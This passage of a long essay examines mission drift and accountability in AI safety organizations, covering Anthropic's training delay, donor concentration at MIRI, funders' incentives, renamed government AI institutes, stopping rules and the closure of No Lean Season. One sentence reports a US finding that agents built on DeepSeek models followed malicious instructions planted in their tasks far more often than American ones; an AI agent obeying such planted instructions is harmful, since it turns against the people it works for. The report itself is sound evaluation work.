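Anthropic's record includes evidence both for and against mission drift. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its calls for caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the list included deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and a rewritten safety policy with weaker promises to stop. Anthropic had also said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of these better, but replied with a list of its costly choices, including strict filters against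 biological weapons and support for a California safety law. He also wrote that influence was "hugely more effective" at the frontier.

### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic made the kind of choice that can test the argument when it delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November 2026 and wanted the time to protect the finished model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

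Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind the figure slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

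| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a six-week delay may be a serious commercial sacrifice even if it gives the world very little extra time. The argument about influence depends mostly on the size of the sacrifice, which is uncertain. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, so investors did not seem to think it had given up much, though share prices move for many reasons. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just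 finished training other models and would have paused anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The first commenter to defend the delay pointed out that OpenAI had also lost time that autumn to safety problems, which would have made waiting a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic.

The delay is mild evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for safety, but not yet that others will follow. OpenAI slowed some of its own training in August, before Amodei's first essay on pacing, because of the Hugging Face attack and its next model's hacking ability. Amodei reports that Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that a White House accord then recommended similar steps for the industry. This is a better example of influence, though the sequence does not show that Anthropic's example caused the recommendation.

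Amodei had opposed slowing down in 2023, arguing that models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack changed Amodei's mind, and an organization that responds to evidence should change its position in this way. But critics doubt that companies should decide when to slow down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, though he accepted that the worry was real. The sale went ahead in November. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns at Anthropic that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

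### Which of these changes were drift

OpenAI disclosed its biggest changes. When it announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, it explained why it needed the money and how the nonprofit would stay in charge. It defended the 2025 restructuring publicly and changed the plan when officials intervened. Even if both decisions were wrong, neither fits the definition of drift, because donors and regulators knew about them and could object. OpenAI was also fairly open about sharing less. It warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce publication, and in 2023 it cited competition as one reason for withholding details of its GPT-4 model.

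OpenAI's move towards products comes closer to mission drift. The company first concentrated on research, then licensed some technology, and then ran one of the world's most popular commercial services. It could defend each step as a way to pay for the next stage of research, which is how programmatic drift usually happens. But it never announced that it had stopped being the kind of organization its founders described, and it kept telling the tax authorities that it did not need a financial return. It also did not announce its edits to the tax form and the 2015 web page, though these matter less than what the company did. OpenAI explained the Preparedness reorganization only after a newspaper had made it public.

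Anthropic has been open about wanting to stay at the frontier and about the downsides of doing so, but a weakness in its case for competing is that it could justify almost any amount of growth. In 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. Amodei now accepts that its lead does speed up progress, and says the strategy has not changed.

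## Donor dependence: how funders shape what organizations admit

Most safety nonprofits have no product like ChatGPT or Claude to sell, so they rely on donations from a few people and foundations. Donor dependence means relying on so few funders that their wishes and beliefs shape what an organization does and reports. Funders can have this influence without giving orders. For example, a director who knows that the main funder admires a method may leave the method's worst results out of the annual report.

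Resource dependence theory is the standard account of funders' power over organizations. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed it in *The External Control of Organizations* from examples including American defence contractors. The theory holds that outsiders control an organization to the extent that it needs what they supply and can't easily get it elsewhere. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains that even a small resource is critical if the organization could not function without it. A laboratory may get free access to a company's unreleased models and still depend on that company more than on the foundation that pays its rent.

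An organization can comply with a funder's demands, though this encourages more demands. It can also look for other sources of money or try to gain influence over the funder. Or it can avoid the demands by controlling information, by giving the impression that it has already met them, or by choosing the criteria for judging its success. A safety laboratory can choose the criteria without lying, by suggesting in its grant proposal that the funder judge it by the number of papers it publishes.

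Nienhüser considers the theory well confirmed. In one study, American firms that relied more on government contracts did more to support women at work, as the government wanted. *Breaking Good?* (Meyer, 2025) describes a more directly relevant Swiss survey of 521 nonprofits. Those under more pressure from outsiders with power over them tended to drift further from their missions, while those that did more strategic planning tended to drift less. But both studies found only correlations, and the Swiss survey did not use a random sample. The theory is also vague about when an organization will comply and when it will hide things. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) responds to the worry that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor.

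### How concentrated MIRI's funding is

Economists measure concentration by squaring each party's share of the total and adding the squares. An organization with one donor scores 1, and one with ten equal donors scores 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same score.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives enough detail to do this for the money it announced in June 2026.

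| Giver | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0 million | 61% | 0.376 |
| An anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% | 0.032 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | 10% | 0.010 |
| About 350 small donors | $1.8 million | 11% | Under 0.001 |
| Total | $16.3 million | 100% | 0.42 |

More than 350 people gave, but a score of 0.42 is equivalent to about 2.4 equal donors. The table incorrectly assumes that the small donors gave equal amounts, but this barely affects the score, which would be only 0.43 even if one of them had given the whole $1.8 million.

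One year's figure can be misleading. The new gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, so it will spend them over several years. If it spread the $10 million over four years and received the other amounts every year, Moskovitz's share would fall to 28% and the score would match that of about 4.5 equal donors. Small donations also vary from year to year, partly because some of MIRI's supporters hold cryptocurrency, which was doing badly in late 2025.

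The score also doesn't show whether a donor has changed anything. MIRI turned to campaigning in 2023, so a gift in 2026 can't have caused that. Moskovitz presumably gave because he found MIRI's existing work worth supporting. Funders can shape a field this way without changing anyone's mind, because only the organizations they agree with grow.

Admitting failure is riskier for an organization with fewer funders. Suppose that admitting a failed method lowers the chance that each funder will renew its grant from 90% to 70%. A laboratory with one funder then has a 30% chance of losing all its funding, up from 10%. For a laboratory with ten equal funders who decide separately, the chance of losing more than half its income rises from almost zero to about 5%. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the laboratory with one funder is much more likely to lose enough to close.

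### Funders who prefer not to know

Meyer and Zucker described funders who want results but meet resistance from people who depend on the organization. In his 1996 article *Successful Failure*, the political scientist Wolfgang Seibel argued that some funders want a problem to be visibly addressed but do not much want results, and would rather not find out whether anyone is solving it.

In a hypothetical city, 2,000 people sleep on the streets. The council won't spend the $60 million a year it would take to house them all, but voters would not forgive it for doing nothing, so it gives a charity $3 million to run a shelter. A careful evaluation might show that the shelter makes no difference to the number of people on the streets, and the council would then have to find more money or admit it had given up. Both the council and the charity are better off if nobody does the evaluation.

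Seibel argued in 1992 that nonprofits are permanently failing and that their failure serves a purpose for society. Meyer notes that economists immediately criticized this view and that few researchers outside German-speaking countries adopted it. One difficulty is that a funder who never asks about results may want to stay ignorant, but may also be busy or trust the people doing the work. Offering the funder a free and credible evaluation would help distinguish these cases, since only a funder who prefers ignorance has much reason to refuse.

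In AI safety, Seibel's argument fits companies and governments better than it fits the main private donors. A company that gives $10 million to outside safety researchers can mention the gift to regulators whether or not the research works. A donor who fears that AI will kill everyone gains nothing from the appearance of progress. Such a donor may still avoid bad news about a favourite project out of pride or loyalty.

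Bad results may also go unreported for a more innocent reason. In *When Funders Aren't Customers*, Keith, Taylor and colleagues (2024) studied six nonprofits in the northeastern United States and built a simulation from their observations. Managers find it hard to show donors what their work achieves, so they report how much of it they do. Money spent on staff training or measuring results would improve the work later, but it reduces the amount of work donors can see now.

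In the simulation, a weak nonprofit can stay weak because donors lose interest when it cuts services to improve itself, before the improvements take effect. To improve, it needs donors to agree in advance to accept less output for a while. A safety laboratory might need this kind of agreement to spend a year building a test that could prove its own method wrong. It could reach one with a single large funder in one meeting, but hardly with 350 small ones.

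### Whether donors respond to evidence

Managers who report activity instead of results are guessing about what donors want. Wood and Karlan (2017), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, worked with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that fought poverty abroad, to test donors' reactions. The charity mailed past donors an appeal that told the story of someone it had helped, and a randomly chosen group received a version that also described scientific research on the programme's impact.

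On average, the research did not change how many people gave or how much. But people who had previously given $100 or more became more likely to give, and gave more, while smaller donors became less likely to give. Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average. If 900 people each give $1 less and 100 people each give $9 more, the total does not change.

Wood and Karlan suggest that the larger donors cared about what their gift would achieve, while the smaller donors gave for the warm feeling, which analysis spoiled. Differences between subgroups are more likely to be due to chance than differences in the whole sample, so this finding needs replication.

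Newer trials are no more encouraging about the average donor. *The Impact of Impact Information on Donor Behavior*, a draft that combines several experiments, describes two rounds of Thanksgiving emails from an international relief charity. In each round, a randomly chosen half of the recipients saw figures for what a dollar would achieve.

| Year | Recipients | Figures shown | Estimated effect on the share who gave |
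|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 182,594 | Unrealistic | 50% to 150% higher |
| 2019 | 79,754 | More realistic | Between 80% lower and 40% higher |

Only about 5 in 1,000 people gave in response to the first email, so even large percentage changes involve few donors. The two rounds also differed in other ways. Still, the results raise the possibility that exaggerated claims bring in money but accurate ones do not. A postal trial with a Swiss charity found a small effect at most.

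Donors judge charities better when they can compare them. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* found that people who judge a charity on its own rely on how much it spends on administration, which is easy to understand, but pay more attention to cost-effectiveness when they compare charities. A recent replication, *Factors impacting effective altruism*, confirmed that donors prefer charities that seem less wasteful and that they like to split their money among several charities, even when giving it all to one would do more good.

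Financial experience does not fully correct funders' insensitivity to how much good their money does. In *Do Investors Care About Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) found that investors would pay considerably more for a sustainable investment, but not significantly more for one that did more good. Dedicated impact investors behaved the same way. Participants had noticed the information, since 95% remembered the exact level of impact. When they compared several sustainable investments, they cared which one did more good, but not how much good it did.

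An interest in effectiveness does not necessarily make donors less willing to fund political work. In *Donor behaviour towards non-governmental organizations*, a study of 759 people, Kolstad (2026) gave some of them information about effective altruism and found no effect on their donations to advocacy groups.

These experiments mostly test the effects of reporting good news, but a failing laboratory has to decide whether to report bad news. The closest evidence is a study of more than 14,000 nonprofit profiles on GuideStar, a website that rates charities on how much they disclose. *Transparency Boosts Donations, Even for Struggling Charities, Study Finds* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2019) reported that more open charities received more donations even when the news was not good. But charities choose how much to disclose, and well-run ones may be better at both disclosure and fundraising.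 Publishing bad accounts is also different from telling donors that the charity's central idea was wrong.

AI safety gets most of its money from a few professional funders. They resemble Wood and Karlan's larger donors more than the smaller ones, and they can compare many proposals at once. That is a reason for optimism, though a donor who gives $100 is very different from one who gives $10 million. Comparing proposals also helps less when only one laboratory is pursuing a method.

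### Who pays for AI safety

The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set it up. It has directed more than $8 billion across all its causes since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million Coefficient Giving granted in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety. Much of this money did not fund research. In a 2025 position paper, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch put the funder's total support for alignment-focused safety research at $336 million, less than it granted for long-term and existential risks in 2025 alone.

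The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller and mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Governments fund their own institutes and also give grants. Some of these sources overlap. Britain's Alignment Project, for example, combines money from governments, companies, investors and philanthropists, so a researcher it supports may not be able to tell which of them is funding the work.

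AI companies are creating a new group of donors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their stakes. Olson expects the sale of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026).

| Source | Scale | Origin of the money |
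|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Nearly $490 million in 2025 for long-term and existential risks | Mostly Facebook, but Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Mainly Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | An additional £120 million promised in October 2026 | Taxes |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion pledged, for all causes | Anthropic shares |
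| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, or about $75 billion, for all causes | Anthropic shares |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI, for all causes | OpenAI shares |

Nobody knows how much of the new money will go to safety. If the co-founders gave away 5% of their pledge each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving's total for AI safety in 2025. The money won't arrive immediately, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

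### Does the money tie the field to the industry?

Jacobin charges that effective altruism has become a way for a small community around the technology industry to fund itself. It adds that safety research on subjects such as interpretability has helped companies improve their models without producing safe AI. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) similarly argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies.

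Investors value Anthropic for future sales of Claude, not for safety research, so its valuation is weak support for Jacobin's claim that AI safety is no longer neglected. The worry about dependence is stronger, and it does not require anyone to be greedy. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of Anthropic shares and intends to give it all away. A law that slowed AI development might cut the value of the shares by a fifth, leaving $2 billion less for malaria nets and vaccines. Even a selfless director would then have a reason to hope the law was unnecessary.

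Moskovitz and Tuna have partly addressed this conflict. A spokesperson said they had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. But if the nonprofit keeps the shares, the money it can give away still depends on how well Anthropic does. Selling the shares and diversifying would remove more of the conflict.

MIRI's donations show that money connected with the AI industry sometimes funds opposition to it. Of the $16.3 million in donations MIRI announced, $11.6 million, or 71%, came from Moskovitz and from a fund supported mainly by Tallinn. Both men were early investors in Anthropic, and MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the kind of work Anthropic does. But MIRI was already well known and had large reserves. A new laboratory with four months of cash, whose researchers might later want jobs at Anthropic, has more reason to be careful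 about what it publishes.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, responded to a separate worry that one funder will dominate. Pollard reports that he sees a great deal of room for other funders and does not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that supports research on the welfare of wild animals, said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That painful lesson came in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it a fund that Sam Bankman-Fried had created. Within a few months, the fund had promised well over $100 million to projects in the movement.

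Having more donors gives an organization little protection if they all got rich from the same company. A laboratory funded by 300 Anthropic employees would have a very low donor concentration score, but a fall in Anthropic's share price could make most of them stop giving at once. They might also dislike the same findings, such as evidence that Anthropic's safety methods don't work.

Donors who choose for themselves would at least be more independent than the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which will be part of the company. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic has ruled out supporting lobbying and political giving through the fund but has not settled who will choose the recipients. A company has good reasons to keep such a fund out of politics. But if the fund became a major supporter of AI safety, groups trying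 to pass laws that bind Anthropic would have to raise money for that work elsewhere, while groups doing technical research would not.

### One informed funder or many small ones

Despite the apparent problems with concentrated funding, a single large funder can stop failing work faster than many small donors can, partly because it can afford to check the work. Suppose an expert review of a laboratory costs $50,000. That is 0.5% of a $10 million grant, but nearly ten times the average gift from MIRI's small donors, which was about $5,150. Each small donor would sensibly leave the review to someone else. *Searching to avoid regret in charitable giving* notes that donors hardly compare charities before giving and rarely learn what their donations achieved.

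A large funder's departure also has more effect than the gradual loss of small donors. If 15% of small donors became disillusioned and left each year, 61% would still be giving after three years. Nienhüser describes a similar pattern in a study of 67 firms over 22 years. Poor results made senior managers more likely to lose their jobs, but managers survived more easily when the shares were spread among many owners. Scattered owners find it harder to organize, and small donors also lack the vote that shareholders have.

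A single funder can close a failing laboratory, but it can also close a good one by mistake. Suppose each funder judges a laboratory correctly 80% of the time and withdraws if it concludes that the work is failing. Suppose also that the laboratory closes only if every funder withdraws.

| | One funder | Three funders who decide separately |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a failing laboratory closes | 80% | 51% |
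| Chance that a sound laboratory closes | 20% | Under 1% |

Whether one funder or three is better depends on how many laboratories are failing and how serious each mistake is. If sound approaches are rare and valuable, three funders are probably worth the waste. But the advantage disappears if all three consult the same adviser and always reach the same conclusion. AI safety funders know one another and read much of the same research, so the field may have less protection against mistakes than the number of funders suggests.

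Large funders also withdraw for reasons unrelated to results. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna gave most of their money, stopped supporting several areas, including wild animal welfare. It wanted to concentrate its attention and limit the controversies it had to answer for. A grantee in one of those areas could have lost its main source of income despite excellent results.

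A funder is most useful as a check when it says what would make it stop funding, for example by paying a grant in stages that depend on agreed results. A laboratory that knows the conditions can report a setback without wondering whether any bad news will end its funding, but it will probably keep quiet if it has to guess.

### When the payer changes the purpose

Government institutes have the most concentrated funding, since a single funder usually supplies nearly all of it. In 2025 the British and US governments used their power as funders to rename their AI safety institutes.

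Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a new team to study criminal uses of AI. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start.

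The institute's later work supports Hogarth to some extent. Within months it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on a central concern of the safety researchers who had welcomed the institute. It has continued to test the most powerful models before release, and its budget has grown. People who wanted a public body to study discrimination by AI systems lost more from the change.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation as more than cosmetic.

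The centre kept testing models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This was a real safety finding, but it also served a government that wanted customers to choose American AI. In 2026 the administration asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review instead of requiring tests. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned that July after about three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head.

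Both institutes depended almost entirely on one funder, and in both countries a different party had taken power since their creation. Because these facts apply to both institutes, they can't explain why the American one moved further from its original purpose. A funder that provides nearly all the money can change an organization, but whether and how it does so depends on what it wants. Both governments announced the changes openly, and elected governments are entitled to decide what public money is for. Staff who joined for the original mission could accept the new one or leave.

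Britain's institute has also shown that an organization with a single funder can deliver bad news, as it did in the letter the prime minister quoted. But a warning about AI gives a government a reason to spend more on the institute that issued it. The institute would show more independence by reporting that its own tests had missed something important.

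## Stopping rules and end dates set in advance

A stopping rule is any condition, written down before work begins, under which a project or organization ends or must justify itself again. For example, a funder might state in advance what would make it stop paying. Failing work rarely stops unless someone knows it is failing, has the power to act, and would not lose too much by acting.

In a typical safety nonprofit, no single person sees early that a project is failing, has the authority to end it, and has little to lose by ending it. The researcher who sees the failure first cannot end the project, the director who can end it may have staked their reputation on it, and the foundation, which would lose little by stopping, relies on the director's reports.

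A rule written beforehand can help with all three. Under it, the team has to run a test by a set date and decide in advance which results would be bad. The rule specifies who decides, and it can settle what happens if nobody does. If funding stops on 30 June by default, the project's supporters have to win an argument to continue it, instead of critics having to win one to end it. A director who ends a project under a rule is also keeping a promise, which is easier than admitting a mistake. Because people write the rule before spending anything, they have no earlier decision to defend. In Simonson and Staw's 1992 research, setting a minimum target in advance was one of the remedies that reduced escalation.

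### Predictions written before the results

Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated record of their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and promises to publish the paper whatever the result, so the researchers do not lose a publication if their hypothesis is wrong.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Psychologists can hardly be right 96% of the time, so researchers probably left many failed predictions unpublished or turned them into successes during the analysis. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas or for repeating studies they doubt, so the promise to publish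 whatever the results may not explain the whole gap.

Preregistration would have helped readers judge Google DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders. The team lowered its expectations of an ideal autoencoder only after the failure, and an estimate written beforehand would have shown by how much. Preregistration makes a failure easier to see and admit, but a laboratory can still publish the failure and carry on with the method.

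### Conditions and staged payments

Drug developers tie their tests to decisions about whether to continue a project. *Risk in CNS drug discovery*, an article on Alzheimer's treatments, advises companies to identify each decision to continue or stop first, then plan the studies that would inform it. Everyone involved should agree in advance on who decides, who only gives advice and what the criteria are. *A primer for academic entrepreneurs on academic-industrial partnerships* recommends a "killer experiment" designed to disprove the hypothesis a project rests on. A team that likes its method is more inclined to choose experiments that would look impressive if they worked.

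A funder can build the same decisions into a grant by paying it in stages. For example, a foundation might make 100 grants of $1 million a year for three years, 70 of them for approaches that cannot work. If a test at the end of the first year fails 80% of those 70 and 20% of the 30 sound ones, the foundation stops 62 projects and saves $124 million. Six of the 62 could have worked, so whether the savings are worth it depends on what those six would have achieved.

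CURE, an American epilepsy charity, regularly reviewed the projects in its research programme on infantile spasms, a severe form of childhood epilepsy. According to *A team science approach to discover novel targets for infantile spasms (IS)*, the leaders of the eight projects met every quarter to present their progress. CURE's staff and advisers ended two projects partway through because the work seemed unlikely to lead to a treatment in time, and said this was no judgement on the quality of the science. That distinction makes stopping less damaging for the scientists, who will need other grants.

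Staged payments let someone whose job does not depend on the project decide whether it continues. They also give the team a reason to propose easy milestones, so the funder needs to know enough to recognize and refuse them.

### Fixed end dates

An end date takes effect without anyone having to show that a condition has been met. A sunset clause, for example, ends a law or an agency on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. Texas has applied sunset clauses to most of its state agencies since 1977, usually on a twelve-year cycle. Before the end date, a commission made up mainly of legislators reviews the agency and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it.

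Over more than four decades, the Texas reviews have ended roughly 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred about 50 more. Around 130 agencies are subject to review, so the rate is about 1.5 endings per 100 agency-years, even counting the mergers. The studies of US federal agencies found rates of 1.5 and 3.8 for broadly similar groups, and most of those agencies had no end date. The comparison is rough, because state and federal agencies differ and the counts define endings differently, but it suggests the Texas reviews do more to change agencies than to end them, since legislators renew most of the agencies they examine.

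An end date can also threaten an agency that nobody wants to close. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, after politicians had used the renewal bill as leverage in other disputes. The governor had to call a special session to save the board.

Foundations sometimes set their own end date. The Atlantic Philanthropies, created by the businessman Chuck Feeney, gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020 as planned. In eJewishPhilanthropy's *Is Non-Profit Impermanence A Synonym for Failure?*, Richard Marker, who advises foundations, describes helping to close a foundation and a charity at about the same time. People mostly celebrated the foundation's work, but the closing of the charity, which was about fifty years old, caused anger and disillusionment. Marker also told a class of graduate students about organizations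 he had helped to start, most of which had lasted fifteen years or more. The students saw them as failures because few still existed. These are one person's impressions, but they fit the idea that a planned closure is easier on an organization's leaders than an unexpected one.

Some research organizations are temporary by design. Germany's main research funder supports its collaborative research centres for at most twelve years and reviews them every four. In the United States, focused research organizations are small institutes formed to build one tool or dataset, and they expect to finish in about five years. A fixed term is easiest where a university employs the senior researchers, as it generally does in the German centres, because they keep their posts when the centre closes. An independent laboratory with a five-year limit may lose its best people in the fourth year, when they start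 looking for their next jobs. A fixed term also closes good laboratories along with bad ones unless someone can tell them apart, so tests are still needed.

### What drug companies learned from ending projects earlier

Pharmaceutical companies have a strong financial reason to stop weak projects, but still find it difficult. *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses "quick-kill" strategies and the barriers to carrying them out. These strategies bring forward decisions to end projects so that fewer drugs fail late and expensively. In a later opinion paper, *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues, 2020), some of the same researchers call the reluctance to stop "progression bias" and argue that failing projects take up people and money that better ones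 need.

Suppose each of a company's candidate drugs has a 5% chance of reaching the market. The company will then work through 19 failures, on average, before its first success. If each failure occupies a team for six years and the success takes ten, reaching the first success takes 124 team-years. Halving the time spent on the successful drug saves only five team-years, while dropping each failure after four years instead of six saves 38. But if by deciding earlier the company also drops half of the good drugs, the average number of failures rises to 39 and the first success takes 166 team-years, more than the original 124.

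AstraZeneca made the best-known attempt to improve these decisions. In 2011 the company reorganized its research around five questions about each project, such as whether it had the right biological target and the right patients, and encouraged staff to seek the truth about their projects. The share of its candidate drugs that got through the last phase of trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

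That is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it came from stopping projects earlier. *Six decades of evidence* notes that AstraZeneca changed many things at once, including how it chose targets and patients. *The endless frontier?*, a study of more than 50,000 drug projects between 1990 and 2017, found that failure rates across the industry had also fallen recently at every stage of clinical research, and that companies were taking less time to identify which projects to drop. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that AstraZeneca's figures cover well-established targets, so they do not show whether the method works for novel biology.

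AstraZeneca also began its reform after an unusually bad period, when some recovery was likely anyway, and its own employees wrote the analysis. A success rate can also rise when a company gets no more drugs approved than before. A company that starts 100 candidates and gets four approved has a success rate of 4%. If it starts only 21 and still gets four approved, its rate is 19%, and it has saved a great deal of money without helping more patients.

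McMeekin and colleagues expect progression bias to be stronger in small companies with only one drug, but offer no data of their own on this. A large company that drops a drug has others to work on, while a small one may have nothing left. The same reasoning applies equally to a safety nonprofit with one method.

### No Lean Season, a charity programme that closed

No Lean Season gave poor rural labourers in northern Bangladesh small loans to travel for work during the hungry months before the main harvest. It began with a 2008 study of 1,900 households, in which researchers offered loans or grants worth about $9, enough for a bus ticket and a few days' food. VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017) reports that the share of households that sent someone away to work rose from 36% to 58%. Spending rose by 30% to 35%, and people in those households ate 550 to 700 more calories a day, about an extra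 meal.

Evidence Action, a charity that expands programmes with good experimental results, took on this one, called No Lean Season. The foundation Good Ventures gave $250,000 in 2014 to explore it and related ideas, then about $2.7 million in three further grants. A trial in 2013 failed to increase migration, possibly because of political violence that year, but one in 2014 did better than the original. In November 2017 GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors, added No Lean Season to its list of top charities. It estimated that the programme did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash.

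By then the programme was growing quickly, from 16,268 households in 2016 to 158,155 in 2017. Evidence Action tested it again at the larger size. According to Apolitical's *Scaling what to do when the evidence disappoints*, the central questions were whether more people migrated and whether their households earned or consumed more. Preliminary results showed no effect on either.

GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* gives three possible explanations. Loan officers may have lent to people who would have migrated anyway, which better instructions could fix. Severe floods may have affected that year's results. Or the programme may not have worked at that scale. GiveWell had expected the programme to produce 80% of the extra migration seen in the most successful part of the 2014 trial. It lowered this to a guess of 40%, which halved its estimate of the good done per dollar.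 In 2018 it removed the programme from its list of top charities, with Evidence Action's agreement.

Evidence Action stopped raising money for the programme in November 2018 but did not close it. It still had more than two years of funding, so it changed the design and began another large trial. In a January interview for WJCT (2019), Karen Levy of Evidence Action repeated its promise that if a programme turns out to have no impact, "then we'll shut it down."

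In February 2019, staff reported that the local organization running the programme might have been involved in bribery. Evidence Action ended the partnership and hired investigators, who could not confirm that anyone had paid a bribe, partly because the partner did not fully cooperate. One funder, Global Innovation Fund, suspended payments after learning of the allegations and of an accident at a brick kiln that had killed five people from households in the programme. Evidence Action estimated that finding a new partner and rebuilding could take one to two years, and in June it announced it was closing No Lean Season. It says the accident did not drive that decision.

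Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* cites both the disappointing trial and the loss of the partner as reasons. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* reports that losing the partner was the deciding factor and led the charity to decide sooner. The charity did not wait for the second large trial, so nobody knows whether bad evidence alone would have been enough to end the program.

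That trial's results suggest that the decision was sound. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the original pilot districts, the loans raised migration by 4 percentage points in 2017, which could have been chance, and by 12 points in 2018. In the new districts, they had no effect in 2018. Even the original districts fell short of GiveWell's reduced guess, which corresponded to about 16 points, given the 40-point increase in the most successful part of the 2014 trial.

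Mitchell and colleagues think loan officers were part of the problem. In 2017 the officers had a target for the number of loans, and the surest way to meet it was to lend to people who already planned to travel. In the lender's own records, the programme would have looked as successful as ever, since about 41% of eligible households took a loan and migrated in both 2008 and 2018. Only a comparison with villages that received no offers showed that most of the 2018 migrants would have left anyway.

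Several things made it possible for Evidence Action to close No Lean Season. The charity had paid for a test that the programme could fail, and separate researchers ran it. No Lean Season was also part of an incubator for experimental programmes, some of which the charity expected to end. It judged them on evidence, cost-effectiveness, potential for growth and fit with its strategy. The charity's leaders could close one of these programmes without closing the charity or losing their own jobs. GiveWell also said publicly that the charity's openness about the bad result had increased GiveWell's confidence in it.

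Closing the programme still cost Evidence Action money. GiveWell directed the programme's leftover funds to the charity's deworming work, but planned to recommend that Good Ventures reduce its next deworming grant by the same amount. Evidence Action also ends programmes for reasons other than evidence. Its list of exited programmes includes an education project that it wound down mainly because it lacked the resources and had shifted its strategy towards health.

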